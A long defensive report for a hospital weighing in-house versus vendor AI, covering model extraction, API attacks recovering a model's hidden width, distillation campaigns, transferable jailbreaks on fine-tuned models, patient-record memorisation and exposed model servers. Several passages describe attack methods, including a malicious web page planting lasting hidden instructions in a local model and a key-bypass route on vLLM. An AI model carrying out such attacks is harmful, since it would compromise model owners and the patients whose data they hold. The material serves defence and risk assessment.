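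The attack also worked on live services. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own Amazon accounts and then extracted them as an outsider would, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Amazon had documented only part of how it prepared the inputs and what kind of model it used, which added one step to the attack because the team had to work out the missing details from the service's behaviour.

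Hiding the probabilities is a better defence. When a service returned only a label, such as "suspicious" or "fine", Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding them still doesn't protect a model this small if nobody limits the number of queries, but thousands of test invoices from one supplier would be hard to miss.

The method becomes impractical as models grow. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown numbers, the team used 11,125 queries, five for each unknown, to make a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. At the same rate, a language model with 70 billion weights would take 350 billion queries. Even that estimate assumes the method would work on such a model, which nobody has achieved. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that recovering all the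 weights of a billion-parameter model from outside remains impractical.

### The hidden width of a language model

An outsider can still recover a small part of a large model exactly. To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. It computes these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers by a matrix W. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, h, and W has one row for each token and h columns. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens in their vocabulary and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

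Because the scores all come from the shorter list, they can't vary freely. For example, suppose a toy model has three tokens, a width of two, and a W whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If its two hidden numbers are a and c, the three scores are a, c and a + c. The third score equals the sum of the first two for every prompt, and an attacker who notices this over many prompts can conclude that only two independent numbers produce all three scores.

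The same reasoning works for a real model. The attacker sends n prompts and makes the n lists of scores the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix whose columns are the hidden lists, then Q = W·H. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others, and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. W has only h columns, so the rank of Q can't exceed h. It rises with each new prompt until it reaches h, then stays there.

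Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on open models whose width they could look up. Because computers round their numbers, the rank has no clear stopping point, so the team looked for the point where further prompts added almost nothing. For five of six models, they got the width right to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 against a nominal width of 768, and found on closer inspection that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

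Commercial services don't return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team combined these two features to reconstruct the full lists. With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
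|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had found the same weakness independently, and their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), soon gave an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, which had cost under $1,000 to obtain.

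The result is mathematically impressive, but it gives an attacker little of the model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, W has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the total. The attacker recovers W only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last one. An attacker who has only the last layer can't run the model or calculate a gradient all the way back to the input.

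After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. A provider can let customers use either of the two features but not both in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It can also add fake dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. A hospital that builds its own summarising tool has an easier option. It can leave token scores out of the tool's output, because a doctor who wants a summary doesn't need them.

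### Distillation

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, keeps the answers and trains another model to minimize the total difference between its answers and the original's across those prompts. The copy can have a different architecture, so keeping the original's architecture secret doesn't help prevent distillation.

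AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

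That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Hundreds of them sent the same kinds of prompt, sometimes with shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

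The numbers have grown since. Anthropic's September report named seven companies and described one campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The report itself, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says Fable and Mythos-class models featured in only one of its misuse cases, a case of distillation.

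Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, since it sells the model that others are copying and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. The three companies it named in February hadn't responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. But the US government now makes the same accusation. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

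The advisory is careless in places. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The advisory is good evidence that the US government believes distillation happened on a large scale, but weaker evidence of who copied which model and when.

Hiding part of a model's output seems to make the model harder to copy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, which are especially useful for training a copy. Anthropic calls its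 evidence early, and it can't count campaigns it hasn't detected. In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that developers were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output.

A campaign of this size is unlikely to target a hospital's letter summariser. The hospital is more likely to be wrongly suspected of running one. Its 200,000 letters a month are more than all the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, and they would come from one customer with nearly identical instructions. High volume and repetition are two of the signs Anthropic looks for. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If a vendor did this to the wrong customer, doctors could receive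 slightly worse summaries with no error message. There is no report of this happening to a hospital, but a bulk customer would be sensible to tell the vendor about the job before starting.

### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

An attacker who can't get the real model's gradients can use those of a substitute. Models that do the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so an input that fools one often fools another. Researchers call this transfer, and it is the strongest objection to relying on keeping a model's structure secret.

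Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They had trained the classifiers in their own accounts but attacked them as outsiders who could see only the labels the classifiers returned. They collected labels for images they had generated, trained a substitute model on those images and labels, and used only the substitute to prepare misleading images. MetaMind's classifier got 84% of the misleading images wrong, Google's 89% and Amazon's 96%. The attackers had to guess the substitute's architecture, but the type, number and size of its layers made relatively little difference.

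If a private model was adapted from a public one, an attacker can download the public model and use it as an even better substitute. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers that developers had adapted from widely used public models. They found ways to identify which public model a classifier came from, then used that model to mislead the classifier with only black-box access.

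Training from scratch breaks this link. *Renofeation* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, found that networks starting from random weights were much more robust to attacks prepared on a public model, but often much less accurate. Most hospitals could not protect a language model this way, because they have far too few letters of their own to train a competitive one from scratch.

Fine-tuning doesn't offer the same protection, and it can make a model easier to fool. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that attacks on text classifiers usually succeeded more often after fine-tuning, especially on smaller models, even when accuracy improved. Fine-tuning GPT-2 to recognise hate speech raised its accuracy by 3.67% on average and the attackers' success rate by 20.4%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the added vulnerability.

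In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct measurement for open-weight language models. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it has been trained to refuse. They fine-tuned five versions of each of eight public models with 7 to 13 billion weights, using a different task for each version. They prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests without any access to the target fine-tuned model, not even to try a prompt on it. Depending on the public model, an average of 62.6% to 89.0% of the jailbreaks worked across its five versions. Further training on human feedback, a common way to make models safer, lowered the success rate only to between 54% and 76%.

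A hospital might respond by keeping the name of its base model secret. The same experiments suggest this would help somewhat. Jailbreaks that the researchers prepared on the wrong public model usually worked less well, but many combinations still succeeded more than 60% of the time. An attacker could also prepare prompts on several popular models and try them all.

The tests show that fine-tuning leaves most of a public model's weaknesses in place, and a hospital has no reason to expect its own fine-tuning to be an exception. However, the 89% figure is not the chance of corrupting a discharge summary, because the tests measured whether a model would answer harmful requests, which isn't the main worry for a tool that summarises letters. All eight public models also date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards.

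### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when attackers know its design. Modern ciphers follow it by keeping only the key secret, which is a short random number. Anyone can study the cipher for faults, and if a key leaks, its owner can replace it in seconds.

A model's weights may be secret, but if someone steals the weight files, that secrecy can't be restored. Weights are also harder to replace than a cryptographic key, because they determine everything the model does and replacing them means training again. Even then, a hospital that starts from the same public model will probably get many of the same weaknesses.

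Tan and colleagues tried to give a model something closer to a cryptographic key. Before fine-tuning, the developer uses a secret random choice to rearrange and rescale the public model's weights without changing its answers. Jailbreaks prepared on the ordinary public version then work less well on the fine-tuned model. On four models, the success rate fell from between 67% and 89% to between 18% and 31%, while the best of six existing defences left it between 47% and 67%. Roughly one attempt in four still worked even with the secret intact, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a cipher. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected weights could approximate the secret.

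AI companies defend secrecy on other grounds. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Carlini and colleagues quote, withheld the architecture, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The competitive reason is sound, since a rival would save money by knowing what worked. The safety reason is also sound, within limits. An attacker without the weights has to send queries, which the owner can count, slow down or cut off. Secrecy can therefore delay an attack, but only if someone is reading the query logs.

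For the hospital group, the value of secrecy depends on the model:

- With an unchanged open-weight model, there is no secrecy to rely on. Attackers have white-box access to an identical copy, and the hospital should plan accordingly.
- With a fine-tuned model, keeping the new weights private is worthwhile, partly because they may contain patient information. Keeping the name of the base model private costs little and helps a little, until a job advert or a conference talk gives it away.
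- With a small model trained on the hospital's own records, such as the invoice checker, secrecy can work fairly well if outsiders get no scores and few attempts. If the web page displays exact probabilities, three queries are enough to end it.

In all three cases, restricting who can query the model protects it more than hiding its structure does. If only the hospital's doctors can use an in-house summariser, outsiders can't collect its answers, which makes it hard to distil or probe even if the hospital publishes the architecture. Outsiders may still get text into it, since some of the letters it summarises come from other clinics. They could craft malicious text using a public model and send it without ever seeing a summary.

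The hospital should therefore give its own testers the weights and let them attack the model with every advantage. It should also limit the damage a fooled model can do. A summariser doesn't need permission to change a patient's record, and the invoice checker shouldn't be the only check on invoices. If a clerk also examined a random 5% of the invoices that the model passed, a supplier who knew every weight and got 20 false invoices past the model would still have only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding the clerk. The hospital could safely tell all its suppliers about this rule, because they still couldn't predict which invoices the clerk would examine.

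## What building and running a model in-house changes

A hospital that runs its summariser on its own machines avoids much of what can go wrong at a vendor. No vendor keeps a copy of the letters for 30 days, and no reviewer at an AI company can open one after an automated flag. A court order requiring OpenAI to preserve its logs would not cover the hospital's data. If the hospital doesn't share the hardware, no other customer can break out of a container to reach its GPU memory or guess its prompts by timing a shared cache.

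In return, the hospital's staff take over work that the vendor's engineers used to do. They must find a model they can trust, adapt it without leaving patients' details in it, connect it to the network without exposing it to unauthorized users, and keep it secure for years. A mistake at any stage can go unnoticed for months because the summaries look as good as before.

### Obtaining the model

Most open-weight models come from public websites where anyone can upload files, and some files are dangerous to open. An older Python format called pickle stores instructions for rebuilding the model, which Python runs when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that copies the server's passwords. Newer formats such as safetensors and GGUF hold only numbers and descriptions, so a hospital should accept only formats like these.

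Even a file with no program in it can exploit a fault in the software that reads it. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, had such a fault until February 2026. A GGUF file lists the position and size of each block of weights. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) explains that an attacker could write a list that overstated how much data the file contained. Ollama then read past the end of the data and into whatever was next to it in memory. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that three web requests were enough to extract passwords for other services and parts of other users' conversations. An exposed server would accept the file from a stranger, so the attacker didn't need to trick anyone into downloading it.

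The software around the model can also be malicious. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to Python's public index with the same name as a component of PyTorch, which most AI developers use. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version for Linux also got the attacker's package, which sent login keys and other files from their computers to the attacker. The most likely sign of such a package is a new outbound connection from the server. Staff can prevent most surprises by fixing the exact version of every package and installing updates first on a machine that holds no patient data.

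Staff can check that a model file is genuine by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's contents, with the one the publisher lists. A model's name alone proves little. In November 2026 the security firm Rapid7 found models called gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus on 1,190 exposed servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights for those models, so these were probably small models under false names, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the scan.

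A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. Most publishers of open-weight models don't release their training data, so the hospital can't find out what the model was trained on. If someone had trained it to leave out drug allergies whenever a letter contained a certain phrase, no known method of inspecting the weights would reliably reveal this. The hospital can test the model on a few hundred letters whose correct summaries are known, both before using it and after every change. This would catch a general fault, but probably not a trigger phrase that nobody thought to include.

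An organisation that runs its own model should test the version it will actually use. Storing each weight in four bits instead of two bytes shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to 35 gigabytes, but leaves only 16 possible values for each stored number. *Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS study of exposed Ollama servers, found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the formats in use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that rounding weights this way can weaken a model's resistance to malicious prompts, and that pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant, can damage its safety training while leaving its ordinary writing intact. A compressed summariser could therefore pass every test on normal letters and still be easier to fool with a malicious one.

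### Training on private records

A model has memorised something if it can reproduce content from its training data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured how often this happens with real patient records. They fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System so that it would suggest diagnoses. Then they gave it part of a training record and checked whether its output matched the original for at least 30 tokens (about 22 words) in a row.

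| Tokens of the record in the prompt | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The original model had never seen the records, so its 7.24% can't come from memorizing them and presumably comes from stock phrases that clinical notes repeat. The increase above that level is due to fine-tuning. Over 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, which the researchers checked against the patients' notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Not every item would identify a patient, since one example is a doctor's signature on a scan report.

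The hospital could remove names and dates before training, but this would not be enough. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals and found 30 identifying details that their detection tool had missed. They also found 98 details that the standard definition of identifying information doesn't cover but a patient might well want to keep private, such as a history of drug use or a death in the family.

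Extraction was easier in this test than it would be for an outsider, because the researchers already had part of each record. But a hospital summariser routinely works under similar conditions. A follow-up letter often repeats the patient's history almost word for word from an earlier letter, which may have been in the training data. The model could then add a detail from the old letter to the new summary, and the hospital would send it to a clinic that was not meant to have that information.

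Training for too long makes memorisation worse. Li and colleagues found that the diagnostic accuracy of a medical version of Llama 3 peaked after seven passes through the data. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the share of memorised outputs had risen from 7.53% to 11.61%. Stopping at the seventh pass therefore limits memorisation without reducing accuracy, but most of the memorisation has already happened by then.

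Removing personal details from the summaries doesn't help much if they remain in the letters. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that models can also leak details that appeared only in the training inputs, which for the summariser are the letters.

The hospital's access rules stop working too. On its file server, a rule can restrict a psychiatric letter to six people. Fine-tuning adjusts one shared set of weights for all the letters, so no separate part of the model contains that letter and there is nothing the rule could restrict. Everyone who may use the summariser gets answers from weights that the letter helped to shape. Deleting the letter later doesn't undo this. The reliable remedy is to fine-tune the public model again without the letter.

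The hospital can avoid the problem by training only on letters that every user of the model may read. If the model needs facts from restricted records, retrieval-augmented generation is safer, because the software can check a user's permissions before it adds a document to the prompt.

Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, offers partial protection. Szep and colleagues found that it greatly reduced leaks in some settings but could make training unstable. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that it doesn't rule out extraction of training data. The method limits how much a record raises the chance that the model will produce a certain text, but that chance may already be high for other reasons.

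Liu and colleagues propose measuring the attacker's effort directly. They call a service (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to extract any protected run of l tokens. With b = 10, that is about 1,000 queries, which an employee could send with a script during a lunch break. With b = 20, it is about a million queries, more than five months of the hospital's normal traffic, so someone should notice the increase.

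A simpler check is to plant invented patients in the training letters, each with a made-up name and diagnosis. After training, a tester gives the model the opening of each planted letter. If the model fills in the diagnosis, it will probably do the same for real patients. Once the summariser is in use, a name, date or place that appears in a summary but not in the letter is a sign of a leak. A short program can check for these details and hold back any summary that contains one. Some of them will be details the model invented, which the hospital should catch anyway.

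### Serving the model

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and requires no password. This is safe on a laptop, but on a server someone has to open it to other machines, and then anyone who can reach it can use or copy its models and add new ones.

A model run in-house can easily be exposed more widely than intended. Ollama's example for Docker, a program that runs software in containers, publishes the port (the numbered entry point for requests) to the outside world by default. A careful programmer might rely on ufw, a common Linux firewall, to block outside requests, but Cornelißen points out that Docker routes traffic around ufw. The programmer would see a firewall rule forbidding the connection and have no reason to suspect that it has no effect.

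Rapid7's scan on 10 November 2026 is the latest count. It found 7,675 Ollama servers open to the internet, with Germany (1,306) ahead of China and the United States. It asked each server for its list of models and sent no prompts. On 4,209 of the servers, or 54.8%, the list showed signs that strangers had been there:

- On 3,091 servers someone had left markers with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own address.
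- On 1,817, someone had made the server fetch a model from a bare internet address. Whoever runs that address then knows that the server obeys strangers and can connect to the outside.
- On 55, the list contained encoded paths to files such as the system's password file. Rapid7 couldn't tell whether the intruders had obtained them.

Some of the markers dated from June, so it seems that nobody had looked at those lists for five months.

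Other counts are much higher, mostly because they measure something different. SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but saw 36% of them only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for most of the activity. Cyera, the firm that found the memory flaw, estimated 300,000. Researchers' decoys also inflate the totals. Censys' *Ollama Drama* excluded machines that ran suspiciously many services, which left about 10,600. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* rep­eated a September 2025 search seven months later, and the count rose from 1,139 servers to over 25,000, partly because the search engine had got better at recognising them.

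*The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys counted exposed addresses for 44 kinds of AI-related software and found that the number rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. Few of the owners seem to have added a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN examined 36,769 exposed AI services and found a basic login gate on 2%.

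An obscure address gives an AI server little protection. The security firm Intruder found AI servers by searching the public logs of website certificates for names that began with "ai" or "llm". *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that a group of 14 decoy servers received its first malicious request within five hours of going online. Over four weeks, the servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of those addresses sent requests for a model to write something, and roughly three quarters of all requests were for information about the servers, such as model lists and software versions.

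Some visitors want free computing time, which SentinelLABS notes they can use to generate spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Others look for credentials. Wiz set up decoys imitating LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to several models, and caught attackers stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). An open server that can search the hospital's documents is worse, because a stranger can ask it to summarise them.

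Setting a password, or key, doesn't always block requests that lack it. vLLM is a widely used program for serving a model to many people at once. On 9 November 2026, Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, tested version 0.33.0 with a key set. vLLM rejected a request without the key at the usual chat address but accepted the same request at another address, "/invocations". It also left its usage statistics readable without the key. Chaudary closed both gaps by putting a separate web server in front of vLLM that forwards only requests to approved addresses. This was one developer's test of one version, but anyone can repeat it in a few minutes.

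A server can also be at risk when it isn't on the internet. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how an attacker could reach such a server through the browser of an employee who opens a malicious page. The page's web address first leads to the attacker's server and then switches to the internal model server, so the browser treats both as the same site and lets the page send commands. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the model. On a summariser, the instruction might be never to mention a particular drug, and no doctor would see the instruction.

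The hospital can look for all of these failures cheaply:

- **From outside:** someone with a phone hotspot requests the model list at the server's public address. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is open. If nothing comes back, they still have to try other ports, newer-style (IPv6) addresses and any tunnels that programmers have set up.
- **From inside:** someone tries every address the server offers, without a key.
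- **On the server:** a program compares the installed models and their stored instructions with a saved copy every night. Rapid7 advises treating a server with an unexplained model as compromised, which means taking it offline, preserving the evidence, replacing every password it held and rebuilding it.
- **In the accounts:** someone compares the tokens the server has processed with the letters in the patient system. In a normal month, 200,000 letters account for 460 million tokens. If the server has processed 600 million, somebody else is using it.

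### Guarding the server and the weights

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and should stop a more capable class of attacker.

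| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the defender adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access rules and logs, multifactor login, fairly frequent updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a separate system, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | More than one person to approve sensitive actions, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
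| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, shielding of data in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection against methods that may be years ahead of public research |

RAND wrote these levels for companies with the most capable models, and a hospital should aim much lower. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of public weights, so the hospital needs to guard its weight files only if it has trained the model further. Few states would mount a priority operation for a letter summariser, but criminals regularly attack hospitals. A sensible target is SL2 plus some of SL3's protection against insiders, because RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

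RAND's judgement of what each class of attacker can do also dates from 2024. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security programme, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A hospital that meets SL2 on paper may therefore face attackers as capable as those RAND placed in a higher class.

**Insiders.** RAND counts on frontier models being too large to steal easily, but a hospital's model is small enough that an administrator could copy its 140 gigabytes over an ordinary gigabit network in about 19 minutes. The hospital can make copying much slower by limiting how much data may leave the machine. A month of summaries comes to roughly a quarter of a gigabyte of text, so a cap of one gigabyte a month wouldn't affect anyone's work. At that rate, stealing the full weights would take more than 11 years, and stealing the 4-bit version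 would take almost three. The hospital can also set an alarm for a sudden rise in outgoing data, which is the sign of a theft, and have an authorized tester check it by trying to copy a dummy file as large as the model.

**Copies and backups.** RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves get hold of weights. A programmer may leave a copy on a test server, for example, and the nightly backup then makes another. Staff should keep a register of all copies and regularly search the network for large files whose hash matches the model's, to find any copies that weren't recorded. Backups also preserve old versions of the model, so a patient's details can survive in a backup after the hospital has retrained the model to remove them. A backup that nobody has restored may not work, and a trial run on a spare machine would show whether it does.

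**Patching.** Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Many owners of self-run servers take far longer to update. In an undated sample of 4,400 exposed Ollama servers, Malware Patrol found only about 7% on the latest version. Even a slow but regular update schedule would have prevented the worst with Ollama's memory flaw, because the fix came out on 25 February, 69 days before Cyera published the details on 5 May. Each week, someone should compare the installed versions with the list of known flaws and record how many days each fix took. If fixes keep taking longer, the hospital no longer has enough staff for the job.

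**Logs.** The hospital needs to know who used the model and when, but a log that keeps every prompt becomes another archive of patient letters. DeepSeek left a log containing users' prompts open to the internet. Recording the user, the time and the number of tokens is usually enough. The log should sit on a machine that the model's administrators can't change, since it records their activity too. A gap in the log is a warning sign. Staff can test the monitoring by sending a request that breaks a rule and checking whether anyone contacts them about it.

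**Outbound connections.** A summariser has little reason to contact the internet. If the hospital lets the server connect only to the few addresses it needs for updates, a stranger can't make it fetch a model from elsewhere, and it is harder for a malicious package to send out stolen data. Staff can check this by trying to reach any other website from the server, which should fail.

An in-house Ollama server can still send data outside the hospital. Ollama offers some models that run in its own cloud, and they appear in the same list as the local ones. Rapid7 found at least one of these cloud models on 79% of the exposed Ollama servers. If the server is signed in to an Ollama account, a doctor who picks a cloud model for a letter sends the letter to Ollama's cloud without noticing. The hospital can turn cloud models off with a single setting.

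### Is a provider's security better?

A large provider surely has a better security team than most hospitals. SL2 calls for qualified staff who are always available, and covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time people. RAND also observes that organisations gain various protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and it advises those with modest budgets against building their own security tools.

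The thousands of open Ollama servers support this reply less than they seem to. None of the scans counted the self-run servers that are properly closed, so they don't show what share is left open. Many of the open ones are in homes. SentinelLABS found that 32% of the exposed hosts were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, whose security teams didn't stop customers from leaving a server open. A provider's skill helps most when the provider runs the whole service. A hospital that rents a machine and installs Ollama itself can still make all the mistakes described above.

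Large providers also fail, as Microsoft did when it exposed 38 terabytes of data. RAND notes that Google and American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A provider is also a more attractive target, because one successful attack can expose many customers. Neither the scans nor RAND's interviews compare breach rates for similar organisations, so this evidence doesn't show whether data is lost more often in-house or at a provider.

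A hospital that sends its letters to a vendor still keeps the originals in its own record system. Anyone who breaks into that system gets them, whichever model the hospital uses. So the hospital's weaker security team guards the letters in both cases, and the vendor's stronger team guards only the additional copy. Which option is safer therefore depends on whether the vendor's copy or the hospital's new server adds more risk, not only on which team is stronger.

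A server adds little risk if only the hospital's network can reach it, it makes no outbound connections and it runs an unchanged open-weight model. An attacker would first have to break into the network, and could then attack the record system directly. Fine-tuning on patients' letters adds to the risk because it puts private details into the model, where the existing access rules don't apply. Even the vendor's default terms are safer than a server open to the internet, since a stranger may find the server within hours and nobody at the hospital may notice for months.

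## Sending less data to the cloud

A hospital that uses a vendor's model instead of running one on its own server can still limit what the vendor receives. It can leave details out of each letter, disguise others, or keep the most sensitive letters in-house. It can also encrypt a letter so that the vendor can process it but not read it. Encryption protects the letter best, but writing one summary this way currently takes hours.

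### Sorting and trimming

The hospital can start by sorting its documents by how much harm a leak would do. Public leaflets can go to any vendor, routine clinic letters can go after some editing, and letters from the psychiatric, HIV and genetics clinics might stay in-house. Sorting by clinic is easy because the patient system already records which clinic wrote each letter, so no model has to read the letters first.

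The next step is to send only the data that the task needs, which the GDPR already requires for personal data. A summary of a clinic letter doesn't need the patient's address, phone number or hospital number. The hospital's software can remove these and add them back to the finished summary. If the data come from separate fields in a record, programmers should list the fields to send rather than the fields to remove. A next-of-kin field added a year later then stays in the hospital unless somebody adds it to the list.

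Trimming doesn't touch the body of the letter, which holds the diagnosis and usually several names and dates.

### Masking a letter

Here is an invented letter, much shorter than a real one:

> Dear Dr Okafor, Thank you for referring Mrs Helen Marsh (born 4 March 1961, hospital number 4471902), head teacher at Millbrook School. She came to the Alder Unit on 12 May 2026 with acute intermittent porphyria and went home on 19 May. We stopped her carbamazepine.

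The hospital's software can disguise it in four steps:

1. It deletes the hospital number.
2. It replaces each name with a label and stores the list of labels and names inside the hospital. Every mention of a person gets the same label, so it stays clear who did what.
3. It turns the date of birth into an age and counts the other dates from the day of admission, which preserves the length of the stay.
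4. It replaces the ward with a label and deletes the patient's job.

The vendor then receives this:

> Dear DOCTOR_1, Thank you for referring PATIENT_1 (aged 65). She came to WARD_1 on day 0 with acute intermittent porphyria and went home on day 7. We stopped her carbamazepine.

When the summary comes back, the software replaces the labels with the real names. The labels are pseudonyms, and because the hospital can reverse them, the GDPR still treats the text as personal data, at least in the hospital's hands. The software should create new labels for each letter. If Mrs Marsh were always PATIENT_8812, the vendor could combine her letters into a medical history.

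Software can easily replace a name once it has found it, but finding every identifying detail in free text is hard. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model for this task, is small enough to run locally and found 98% of the personal details in a general-purpose test. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) tried the model with default settings on real nursing notes in which realistic fakes had replaced the 889 identifying details, and the model missed 597 of them.

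| Tool | Details missed, out of 889 | Share missed | Share of its removals that were real identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's combination of detectors | 10 | 1.1% | 54% |
| deid, an older tool using rules and word lists | 24 | 2.7% | 73% |
| Stanford/Penn, a model trained on clinical text | 35 | 3.9% | 64% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 597 | 67.2% | 59% |

Burkin built the winning tool and adjusted it on similar notes from the same hospital, while Privacy Filter and the Stanford/Penn model were not adjusted on such notes. The older tool also had an advantage, since its word lists came partly from these notes. Even so, the difference between 10 and 597 is too large for tuning alone to explain.

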